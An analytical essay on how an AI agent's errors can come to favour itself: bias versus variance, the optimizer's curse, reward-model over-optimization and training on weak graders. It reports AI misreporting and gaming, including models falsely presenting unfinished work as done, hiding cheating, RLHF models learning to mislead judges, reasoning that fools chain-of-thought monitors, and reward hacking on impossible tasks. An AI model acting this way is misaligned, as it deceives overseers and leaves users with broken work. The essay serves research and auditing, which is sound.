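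The abstract emphasizes that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM (2026) objected to this emphasis in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He read the results as showing that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. For example, he noted that Gemma3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. He had first claimed that coherence increased in almost every experiment, but softened this after a reader corrected him.

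One of the paper's authors replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, since incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings. Those two were the optimizer task and the 2023 survey, which the paper reports again as evidence, and neither measured the errors of a large language model. For language models, the fairest summary is in the authors' revised blog post, which says the relationship is inconsistent.

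### What averaging removes

Averaging several answers is the simplest way to make a model's errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and combined them into groups of up to 32. They compared ten groups that shared no answers. With E answers in a group, the variance fell as 1/E and the bias didn't change, as theory predicts.

For the guesser in the four-option question, one guess has a squared bias of 0.75 and a variance of 0.75. Averaging 32 guesses leaves the squared bias at 0.75 but reduces the variance to 0.75/32, or about 0.023. The total error nearly halves, and almost all of what remains is bias, so error-incoherence drops from 50 percent to 3 percent even though the guesser's motives haven't changed.

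Averaging complements the correction in Hanson's model, which removes the average error and leaves the scatter. Averaging helps less when a model acts as an agent than when it answers test questions. A hospital can ask for 32 estimates of a saving and take the mean, but it can't place the same order 32 times and average the results. The researchers also say averaging is less useful for actions in the world, because these often can't be undone.

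### Consistent errors that serve no goal

Suppose a model has learned the wrong formula for a chemical compound. On a four-option question about the formula, it picks the same wrong option on every run, so it has a squared bias of 2 and no variance. A model that knew the formula but always picked that option to mislead the examiner would get the same score. A model that always answered correctly would also get this score if the answer key were wrong, because the calculation assumes the key is correct.

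"Bias" in this research therefore means any consistent departure from the target. Hägele and colleagues introduce it as the kind of failure that will look like misalignment, whereas variance will look like an industrial accident. But bias doesn't look like misalignment in the chemistry error, which is plain incompetence, or in the gold-coin agent, whose errors are entirely bias because it uses 22/7 for π.

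RobertM objects that the smaller networks in the optimizer experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path to the lowest point and stopped short of it, not because they tended to aim somewhere else. He distinguishes between bias caused by a lack of ability and bias caused by a lack of *propensity*, roughly a disposition to do the right thing, and argues that only the second resembles misalignment. If he is right, the rapid fall in bias as the networks grew is weak evidence about misaligned superintelligence, because that bias came from incompetence.

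An author replied that he found the distinction confusing, since a propensity is just a tendency to behave in some way and a lack of ability can cause one. He asked whether RobertM meant "intention". His point about the wording is fair, but the comparison is still flawed. The network that stops short and a network that aims at something else need different remedies, and we can't tell them apart by the size of the bias.

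A reader who defended the paper had a better argument. A capable agent with the wrong goal usually has no reason to act at random, because it can work out the best way to reach that goal and do it every time. Its failures should then be consistent, so inconsistent failures are at least some evidence against this kind of misalignment. Another commenter replied that acting unpredictably is sometimes the best strategy, as in poker. Also, even if misaligned agents tend to make consistent errors, such errors don't establish misalignment, because many agents that make them are merely wrong.

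### A share of the error and its size

RobertM's other main complaint is that error-incoherence is a ratio. He imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. At least 99.9 percent of its error is variance, even though it makes hardly any errors of either kind. He asks why such a score should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue goals of its own. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this measure.

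The author who replied accepted the point about the broken model but thought that the almost perfect model would be in a much better position than one dominated by bias, because if it did pursue a wrong goal, it would be less likely to pursue the same one across runs. He said the paper uses a ratio because AI companies already work hard to reduce the total error, and he wanted to know what the remaining failures would look like.

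That is reasonable to want to know, but a hospital would also need the dollar amounts. If B's figures become more erratic but still overstate its savings by $100 on average, its error-incoherence rises even though the hospital loses track of just as much money.

The two men also disagreed about *deceptive schemers*, AI systems that hide their goals until they can act on them safely. The author thought such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended. But this assumes that the system acts on its hidden goals during the test. RobertM expected a schemer to look friendly and incoherent during measurement, since it would behave well on purpose and make only ordinary mistakes. He seems right, because the split can describe only the errors that a model makes while someone is testing it.

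### How the authors revised their claims

One of the authors accepted part of the criticism in a reply below RobertM's post. He agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. He wrote that he and his coauthors had not studied how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single run resemble each other. He also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

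The revised paper and the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* use the term error incoherence. In the blog post, the authors replaced "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with a narrower statement about errors and added a paragraph on the limits of their framework. They now describe their results as "a piece of evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. The revised abstracts still predict that AIs will be "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal", but the experiments only weakly support this prediction because they didn't measure goals.

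### Three failures inside one number

Another LessWrong post accepted the finding about length but argued that the score mixes three kinds of failure. In the first, an agent reads something important early in a long task and loses track of it by the time it acts. In the second, the agent never learns of a danger that one question or search would have revealed. In the third, the agent considers all the relevant information but still makes the wrong choice, because training left it with the wrong values for that situation.

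The post proposed a way to separate them. The tester first shows the agent the forgotten information again, just before it decides. If the agent now acts correctly, the failure was of the first kind. If it doesn't, the tester gives it an explicit way to ask for more information and checks whether it does. Failures that remain after both changes are candidates for the third kind. The writer expected few to remain and thought that lost information explained most of the incoherence, but hadn't run the test.

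An auditor would learn more from this procedure than from the split into bias and variance, because it involves changing a possible cause and observing the result. The procedure also shows again that bias is only loosely related to motive. An agent that never checks whether a supplier is still in business would make the same mistake on every run, so its carelessness would count as bias.

### The part of the bias that matters

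Hägele and colleagues also divide bias itself, in a short passage near the end of the paper:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

The first term is the average gap between what the model does and what its training objective rewards. Its name comes from "mesa-optimizer", a trained model that is itself an optimizer. The second term is the gap between the training objective and the one the developers intended. "Spec" is short for "specification".

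In the earlier example, a hospital does best with 100 boxes of gloves but rewards its agent for discounts, which are highest at 112. An agent that has learned this imperfectly might order 106 boxes on average. Its bias_mesa is 106 − 112 = −6 and its bias_spec is 112 − 100 = +12, for a total bias of +6. If further training brings the average order to 112, bias_mesa becomes zero, but the total bias rises to +12 and its square rises from 36 to 144. Training has made the agent's orders worse for the hospital by making the agent better at earning the reward.

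According to the paper, variance and bias_mesa should shrink as models become more capable, so bias_spec would come to dominate the error if the training objective is wrong. The paper therefore concludes that research on badly chosen objectives matters relatively more.

A test for self-favoring errors would have to count all of bias_spec, since a wrong training objective is a proxy goal. It would have to count only the part of bias_mesa that consists of errors toward any other goal the system picked up in training. But bias_mesa also includes the false belief about chemistry, so an auditor would have to measure tilt to separate the two.

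The authors believe that their tasks had no meaningful misspecification. If so, nearly all of the bias they measured was bias_mesa. On most of the tasks, nobody could say which errors would favor the model, because picking option B on a chemistry question, for example, serves no obvious interest.

Unlike the other questions, some of the safety questions ask about the model's own survival. Hägele and colleagues give one about being disconnected as an example of very high variance, because Sonnet 4 switched between options A and B on almost every run. But if A and B were the only options, every answer that missed the target was the same. If that answer favored the model's survival, all of Sonnet 4's errors on the question were self-favoring. Random guessing would have produced much the same pattern, so even these errors would suggest misalignment only if Sonnet 4 gave that answer more often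 than a model with no stake in being disconnected.

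## How choosing and checking make random errors one-sided

An agent with no stake in a result can still make errors that mostly favor its own decisions. People usually see only the estimates for the options it chose, or the results it didn't recheck. If choosing or checking depends on how an estimate came out, the remaining errors can fall mostly in one direction even when the original errors were random.

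### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent compares ten suppliers that would all save the hospital the same amount. The agent estimates the savings honestly, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of $100 in the errors. It picks the supplier with the highest estimate. Because the suppliers are equally good, this is the supplier whose savings it overestimated most, by $154 on average.

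Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They define an option's "true value" as what someone would find with unlimited time, money and computing power, so the errors they study are approximation errors. With normally distributed errors and equally good options, the chosen option's value is overestimated by an average of 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

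Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that unbiased estimates never produce the opposite effect. Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value. Call the option the agent chooses c and the truly best option b. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because no option is truly better than b, and the second because the agent chose the option with the highest estimate. The last term, the error on one fixed option, averages zero, so the error on the chosen option must average zero or more.

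The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the agent then picks the best one more often. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, it picks the best one 73 percent of the time and still overestimates its choice by 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave the overestimate as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler corrected it in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation. The curse also weakens when the estimates share their errors. If the agent uses the same wrong price forecast for every supplier, all ten estimates are off by the same amount and picking the highest adds no further error.

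The curse could account for all of Agent B's $100 tilt. If the twelve suppliers for each item are equally good and B's estimates have a standard deviation of about $61, the highest of the twelve will be $100 too high on average. The hospital could test this by asking B for its estimates for the eleven suppliers it rejected. If the curse is the cause, those estimates should be about $9 too low on average, because the errors on all twelve average zero. If B had padded every estimate, the rejected ones would probably also be too high.

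### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as noisy and mixing it with a prior estimate, meaning what the agent would have expected before analyzing that option. If the true values are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and the errors are normal with variance σ², then

corrected estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so the agent moves every estimate halfway back toward m.

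Suppose the suppliers' true savings average $500 with a standard deviation of $100, and the agent's errors also have a standard deviation of $100. The highest of ten estimates will average about $718, but the true saving from that supplier will average $609. An agent that reports its estimate at face value therefore overstates the saving by $109 on average. An agent that moves its estimate halfway toward $500 reports $609 on average, which matches the true average.

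In this example, the correction doesn't change which supplier the agent picks, because it keeps the estimates in the same order. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. If one supplier's estimate is $700 with an error of $100, the agent should correct it to $600. If another's is $660 with an error of $50, the fraction is four fifths and the corrected figure is $628. The second supplier is then the better choice.

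Hanson argues that an agent that wanted accuracy would learn its average error and subtract it. An agent that never corrects for the curse might therefore seem to prefer the higher figure, though there are several innocent reasons for not correcting.

The agent may not have a reliable prior. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, and practitioners have the same problem. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) describe it at Meta, where the company can use the same online experiments to pick a change and to measure how well it worked. They warn that the correction is sensitive to the choice of prior. In the paper's 2026 version, the researchers simulated 10,000 experiments. With the true prior, the correction removed the average error completely, while the face-value estimates stayed too high. But a purchasing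 agent would have to estimate its prior from past orders.

It may also never learn that it was wrong. Smith and Winkler point out that decision makers usually never learn the true value of the option they chose. The agent's savings depend on what the hospital would otherwise have paid, which nobody observes.

Finally, the agent may not need the correction for its job. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective. If the hospital only wants the agent to pick a supplier, and the agent's estimates are all equally noisy, the uncorrected estimates lead to the same choice as the corrected ones. They mislead only when the agent also reports them as savings.

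Failing to correct is therefore incompetence unless there is further evidence. An agent could provide such evidence if it has hundreds of audited orders to learn from and readily discounts the suppliers' claims, showing that it knows how to correct an estimate, but never discounts its own reported savings.

### Overestimation in Q-learning

The curse also operates inside learning algorithms, in figures that nobody may ever read. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Q-learning, a popular method from 1989, keeps an estimate, called Q, of the total future reward that each action in each situation will lead to. After every step, the program moves the Q of the action it just took toward

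reward received + γ × (highest Q among the next actions)

where γ is a number, usually just below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. The highest Q is the largest of several noisy estimates, so on average it is too high, like the estimate for the best-looking supplier.

The problem is worse in *Q-learning* than in the hospital example, because the inflated figure becomes the target for the previous action, whose own inflated Q can then become a target. *Adapting Double Q-Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that errors travel backward through the steps and accumulate as the program learns.

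Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning as a remedy in 2010. The program learns two sets of estimates, using one to choose the best-looking next action and the other to value that action. If the second set's errors are independent of the first's, they are no more likely to be high for the chosen action than for any other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) confirms that when actions have equal true values and the errors are independent and normal, a single set of estimates is biased upward, while the double version is unbiased.

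When the actions differ in value, double Q-learning tends to underestimate the value of the best action. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and the only other action is worth 8, and the program picks the wrong one a quarter of the time when it uses the first set. The second set values each action correctly on average, so the resulting estimate averages 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.5, below the 10 that the program could get. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) describes a variant in which the designer adjusts the bias with a single setting. Of two programs with the same reward, one can therefore overestimate and the other underestimate because of a technical choice unrelated to their goals.

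Choosing an action with one estimate and valuing it with another reduces overestimation only to the extent that the two estimates have different errors. In Double DQN, a version of this method for neural networks, the network that values the action is an older copy of the one that chooses it, so the two share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) finds that Double DQN removes only part of the overestimation.

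These overestimates make the program's plans look good, but they can stop it from learning the best way to act, so it earns less reward. An auditor who set d to +1 whenever a program overestimated its own plan would find a large tilt in a program that gains nothing from the errors.

### Optimizing against a learned reward

AI companies often train language models with a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones people prefer. Its score is a proxy for those preferences. An optimizer that searches for high scores will find some good answers and some that the reward model has overrated.

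Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could look up the score they treated as true for any answer. They trained proxy reward models on its judgments, then optimized against the proxies. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model's answers and the original model's. The gold score at first rose with the square root of this divergence, then fell beyond some point, even though the proxy score could keep rising.

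The basic optimizer's curse doesn't predict that fall. In the example where the agent halves each estimate's distance from $500, comparing more suppliers inflates the highest estimate further, but the chosen supplier's true saving still goes up. For the true value to fall, the errors must get worse among the top-scoring options. This could happen if optimization leads to unusual answers that the reward model learned little about.

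More data on people's preferences allows more optimization, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among random draws from a normal distribution, using noisy comparisons between them. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

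where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the optimizer may use. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and an optimizer can't tell any other answer from an average one. It can do no better than the best of those 2M draws, and the expected value of the best draw grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. By this formula, 500 times as much data raises the attainable gain by only about 40 percent.

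To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a gold model with 70 billion parameters judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those judgments. For each of 128 new prompts, a proxy picked the answer it rated highest from as many as 8,192 candidates. They recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached as the number of candidates grew. When the judgments had no noise, the predicted curve explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit almost as well, and slightly better with noisy judgments. They haven't yet tested the formula with human judges or by training a model against the proxies.

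Larger models don't clearly solve the problem. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes research in which larger reward models led to higher gold scores, but the size of the model being optimized made little difference in a study that compared only two sizes. More capable agents also often exploit badly specified rewards more. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, with smaller gains each time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the finished system with human judgments held out from training. This is the same remedy as in double Q-learning, since the judgments used to measure the result were not used to select it.

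### Checking only the unwelcome results

Random errors can also become one-sided after an agent has made its choice. Suppose B has to determine whether each of 1,000 deals saved the hospital money, and half of them did. B checks honestly, but its method gives the wrong answer 20 percent of the time, whether or not the deal saved money. When B finds a saving, it reports that result. When it finds none, it repeats the check and reports the second result.

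| | Deals with no real saving | Deals with a real saving |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deals | 500 | 500 |
| First check is wrong | 100 | 100 |
| B checks again | 400 | 100 |
| Second check is wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong final reports | 100 + 80 = 180 (36%) | 20 (4%) |

B wrongly reports a saving on 36 percent of the deals that had none, but misses a saving on only 4 percent of the deals that had one. 90 percent of its errors favor it. An inspector who watched any single check would find nothing wrong, because the imbalance comes entirely from B's decisions about which checks to repeat.

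B made 500 extra checks and still got 200 deals wrong, as many as if it had checked each deal once. The extra checks only moved errors from one side to the other. This calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently. If the second check always repeated the first one's mistake, B would make 100 errors on each side, and its errors would favor neither side.

Whether rechecking only the unfavorable findings is biased depends on how often those findings are wrong. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 deals really saved money. B's first check will then find no saving on 260 deals, and 180 of those findings will be wrong. Its 740 favorable findings will include only 20 errors. An agent that only wanted accuracy would follow the same rule as B and recheck the 260. Doing so reduces the errors from 200 to 72, with 36 in each direction.

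### Errors in published statistics

Psychologists have studied a human version of this problem in their own journals. Many papers report a *p-value*, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is "significant", and significant results are easier to publish. Readers can catch some errors without the data by recomputing the p-value from other numbers in the paper.

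Marjan Bakker and Jelte Wicherts checked the statistical results in 281 articles for *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals* (2011). Around 18 percent of the results were wrong, and around 15 percent of the articles had at least one error that changed a conclusion about significance. Caperos and Pardo (2013), in a similar study of Spanish journals, recount that such errors more often made a nonsignificant result look significant than the reverse. Bakker and Wicherts asked authors whose articles had errors for their raw data to find out what had gone wrong, but only 24 percent shared it.

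Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used a program called statcheck to recompute about 258,000 p-values from eight journals. Recomputing reversed the significance of 1.56 percent of the results reported as significant, compared with 0.97 percent of those reported as nonsignificant. The error rate was higher for results reported as significant in seven of the journals and equal in the eighth. The study's totals for each journal imply about 3,100 errors that made a result look significant and about 500 that made one look nonsignificant.

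Honest errors wouldn't be evenly split between those that favor the authors and those that don't, however. Nuijten and colleagues describe an author who correctly reports a p-value below 0.001 but types the test statistic as 1.203 instead of 12.03. Statcheck then counts a truly significant result as one wrongly reported as significant. Nearly four fifths of the reported results were significant, so even random typing errors could produce more apparent mistakes in the authors' favor. An error is also more likely to move a p-value of 0.06 below 0.05 than one of 0.78.

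Nuijten and colleagues offer three explanations for the remaining tilt. Researchers may round p-values down on purpose, as about a fifth of psychologists admitted doing in an earlier survey. They may fail to double-check results that fit their expectations, much as B fails to recheck its savings. Or they may err equally often in both directions, with journals then publishing the papers in which an error happened to produce a significant result. These explanations can't be distinguished using the data.

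Krawczyk (2015), in *The Search for Significance*, examined more than 135,000 p-values from experimental psychology and found that authors round them down more readily than up. He stresses that this doesn't show conscious fraud. He thinks it more likely that some researchers who can choose between two analyses sincerely conclude that the one giving 0.048 is right and the one giving 0.065 is wrong.

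### What the honest baseline should include

The optimizer's curse belongs in the honest baseline, because an agent with no interest in reported savings would also overestimate the best-looking of twelve suppliers. Whether this comparison agent should correct for the curse is less clear, since an honest agent would do so only if it knew how, and it might not. The hospital can find out by building the comparison agent from the same model, without the reward for reported savings, and giving it the same orders. If it also reports its estimates at face value, B's failure to correct is probably a gap in skill. The inflated values in Q-learning also belong in the baseline if the comparison agent learns by the same method, because it would inflate them too.

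Honest selection error explains only part of reward-model over-optimization. Suppose B drafts 100 purchasing plans and submits the one with the highest predicted rating. The comparison agent should also draft 100 plans, but choose using an equally noisy estimate of what the hospital wants. It will also overestimate its favorite plan, which is an honest error. Any further bias in B's plans comes from the difference between the rating and the hospital's interest, which the criterion is meant to detect.

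The agent doesn't cause a tilt that arises because someone else filters the results. If the hospital's managers read only the reports with the largest savings, those reports will be too optimistic even if the agent corrected every estimate perfectly. The auditor should therefore sample from everything the agent produced.

The baseline should include repeated checks justified by a result's unreliability and exclude those made only because the result was unwelcome. The hospital may be able to see the difference in the agent's logs. When half the deals save money, B's favorable and unfavorable findings are equally reliable, so an agent with no stake would have no accuracy-based reason to recheck either kind more often. If the logs show that B rechecked 80 percent of the unfavorable findings and 5 percent of the favorable ones, the hospital has found a source of the tilt without auditing any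 deals.

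## How training leaves errors that make work look better than it is

If B rechecks only the deals that seem to have saved nothing, it may have learned this in training. Companies train agents by having them attempt many tasks, scoring each attempt and adjusting the model to do more of whatever scored well. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. No grader catches every error, and the agent learns from the score rather than from the quality of the work.

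### Errors the grader misses

Suppose the hospital trains B on orders that each include a few hard-to-find items. At first, B tries to buy everything on 60 percent of orders. On 20 percent it skips the hard-to-find items and says so, and on the other 20 percent it skips them without saying so.

A clerk spends five minutes on each report and passes or fails it. She fails every report that mentions a gap. She also fails 20 percent of the full attempts, because buying the hard items leads to mistakes she can see. She notices only one silent omission in ten. The hospital then trains B to imitate the reports that passed, so each habit's share of the next batch equals its share of the passing reports.

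| What B does | Clerk passes | Share at first | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to buy everything | 80% | 60% | 73% | 48% |
| Skips hard items and says so | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Skips hard items silently | 90% | 20% | 27% | 52% |

After one round, B looks better and is better, because it tries to buy everything on more of its orders. After ten rounds, the clerk passes 85 percent of B's reports, up from 66 percent, but B tries to buy everything on fewer than half of its orders and never reports a gap.

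This can happen even if B doesn't want a good rating or know that the clerk exists. Silent omission spreads only because it passes more often than an honest attempt. If the clerk looked harder and passed only half of the silent omissions, ten rounds of the same training would reduce them to 0.3 percent of orders. Difficult tasks are the most likely to produce this tilt, because honest attempts visibly fail more often and gaps are harder to spot. Unlike the optimizer's curse, in which selection acts only on a set of estimates, this training changes the agent, which will go on omitting items when nobody is grading.

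### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well on human judgments or on an automatic imitation of them. The models had only 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old, but the experiment is still one of the clearest demonstrations of the mechanism.

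In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a general reward model, based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and another with a reward model specific to the task. In the other task, a model wrote programs. The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

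| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. The last two columns cover only the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare how convincing its errors were. The judges used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazier.

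The programming task shows the mechanism most directly. In a pilot study, judges had tested each program with only two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, out of an average of 34. A program that handled simple inputs but broke on complicated ones earned the full reward. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test a judge wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. Its programs also had fewer helper functions and were harder to read, so judges had to rely even more on their tests.

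When answering the questions, the model already invented evidence before training, but the evidence it invented afterward was more plausible. It also stopped revealing its errors by defending one answer at the start of an argument and the other at the end.

The best honest baseline is a model that Wen and colleagues trained the same way but rewarded for being correct. It gave more correct answers than the model trained on the flawed reward, and when it was wrong, it misled the judges far less often. The extra tendency to mislead therefore came from the flawed reward, not from the additional training.

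They also looked for signs of deception inside the programming model. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, had detected that model's flawed programs almost perfectly. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. That model may have had no deceptive intent, or the probe may have missed it, so this result is weak evidence about motive.

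### Reasoning toward the rewarded answer

Developers can have a second model monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied how the reasoning changes when a model's instructions conflict with what its training rewarded.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, the model had to recommend one of two options, and they rewarded it for consistently making a different choice in each setting: the safe option, the risky one, the immediate payoff or the delayed one. After each of ten rounds of training, they gave it about 60 new prompts along with a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite behavior.

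As training continued, the models followed the constitution less and increasingly argued that they were following it. Howe and Carroll call this *motivated reasoning*, or reasoning toward a conclusion the reasoner already favors. One model, told to choose the greatest long-term benefit, took the immediate payoff and dismissed the later one because "I may not even need it in a year". The model trained on safe choices and the one trained on risky choices each distorted the principles to favor the kind of choice it was trained on.

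A larger model rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers rated 50 of the same examples, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of the model's.

The reasoning also misled a monitor. Howe and Carroll asked another copy of Llama 3 whether each response obeyed the constitution, first showing it only the answer and then the answer with the reasoning. In all five settings, training increased the number of violations that the monitor caught from the answer alone but approved after reading the reasoning. A larger monitor made this mistake on no more than two of about 60 responses.

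The researchers ran each experiment once, on one small model, and trained it only on examples that conflicted with its later instructions. In the settings with two options, the main prompt had the model give its preferred answer before considering the principles, which encourages it to justify a choice it has already made. A stricter prompt without that step usually produced the same trend, though less smoothly.

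Even so, the experiment shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on an agent's account of its reasoning. The training put no direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, yet the reasoning came to favor the rewarded answer. Howe and Carroll point out that such reasoning could be completely faithful to how the model reached its answer and still mislead the reader.

### One researcher's experience with Claude

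Large commercial models may have a similar problem. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt described his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The post is based mainly on his own experience, and he didn't count errors systematically. He often gives the models very hard tasks that are difficult to check, and leaves them to work alone for a long time. He expects such problems to be much less common in ordinary use.

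He complains most often that the models reported unfinished work as finished. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code to an asynchronous design, in which one part of a program can wait while others continue. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. Its report described keeping the old versions as a deliberate choice to preserve compatibility.

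The models also played down problems. One ran a script to set up some new computers and told Greenblatt that the job was done, although the script had printed errors. When he found that the machines didn't work and asked about it, the model already knew that the script had failed.

Greenblatt also saw undisclosed cheating, especially from Opus 4.6. In one case, several agents were competing to raise a score, and one raised it by blatantly cheating. The model assigned to merge their work and describe the differences didn't clearly mention the cheating, and Greenblatt wasted time on the result. On some kinds of task, he saw cheating in well over half of the runs. He almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a poor job.

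Greenblatt coined the term *apparent-success-seeking* for models' general tendency to make their work look successful, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He attributes it to training on tasks that are hard to grade. He suspects the models have a patchwork of "subconscious" drives and heuristics that did well in training, together with motivated reasoning. He doesn't think they have a coherent hidden goal or are sabotaging his work.

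He also concedes that many of his examples could reflect limited ability. When a model replaces a hard problem with an easier one, for instance, it may not understand that the easier version is useless. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text, perhaps because training had penalized running out. That would be a fairly innocent reason to stop early, but the model never reported that it had rushed.

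When Greenblatt asked whether a model had completed all of his instructions, it would typically admit at once that it hadn't. The model's honesty counts in its favor, but it also shows that a single question was enough to correct the report. By Hanson's argument, a bias that takes so little computation to correct needs some explanation other than limited computation.

The omissions were selective, at least in the cases Greenblatt remembered, so forgetfulness alone probably doesn't explain them. An agent that merely forgot things would leave out its successes too, but he describes reports with long lists of completed work, sometimes with check marks.

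He also observed that the models often claimed a result was impossible when it was probably achievable. This fits the pattern less well, because such a claim makes the work look less successful, though it also excuses the agent. An auditor who counted both exaggerated success and exaggerated difficulty as self-favoring, without deciding beforehand which to expect on each task, could find a self-favoring bias in almost any agent.

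Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that these specific problems would shrink greatly within a year and a 45 percent chance that they would almost disappear. He thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work. That would follow from the grader mechanism, because training can only remove errors that somebody notices.

### Replies to Greenblatt

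One commenter, who works at an AI company, thought the post neglected the good news. He argued that current models don't scheme against their developers or strategically cover up their mistakes, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that they generally admit mistakes but was less sure that they don't cover them up.

Another reader thought Greenblatt was too generous, and wrote that all his observations could come from models trying as hard as they can to do whatever training would have rewarded. The post doesn't rule this out. On tasks that resemble the training tasks, a model with habits that scored well and a model that wants to score well would behave much the same.

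Greenblatt had also written that he would consider a human colleague who acted like this "pathologically dishonest". A commenter objected that a manager who saw a hundred junior employees each make the same mistake once wouldn't call them that. This is a good objection to judging a model's character from many separate runs, because a model usually starts each run without memory of the last. It is a weaker objection to the criterion, which is only whether the errors tend to make the work look better than it is. If a hundred new employees all overstated their work, anyone would wonder how the company had trained or selected them.

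Several readers described similar experiences. One, the head of a software security company, said that the model always reports something, and that when it can't find a real vulnerability, it describes harmless features of the code as problems. Greenblatt's coding agents understated problems and this security agent exaggerated them, but both errors made the agent look successful at its assigned job. General optimism about code would explain only the coding agents' errors. This is only another anecdote, but a researcher could test the pattern by measuring the same model on both kinds of task.

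One commenter doubted that separating alignment from capability was helpful here. Another used that distinction and suggested that the capability problem may be more serious because it is harder to notice. Future models might seem well aligned but still be unable to solve hard alignment problems reliably, producing solutions that only look good to people and to the models themselves.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

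AI companies measure some of this behavior themselves and publish the results in *system cards*, documents that describe how a new model was tested. Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company had given the model coding problems that were impossible to solve legitimately, so the model could appear to succeed only by cheating. *Section 4a*, part of a third party's online summary of the card, gives the coding results. *Reward Hacking*, from the same summary, adds impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface.

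| Share of impossible tasks with cheating | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no special instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, no special instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The instruction helps to separate misunderstanding from other causes. If a model cheats because it doesn't realize that a trick is unwelcome, telling it so should reduce the cheating. On the coding problems, the instruction nearly halved Mythos Preview's rate, so misunderstanding may explain much of its cheating, but it still cheated on one problem in five. Opus 4.6 cheated more on the computer tasks with the instruction than without it. Misunderstanding can't easily explain that increase, though it might be due to chance.

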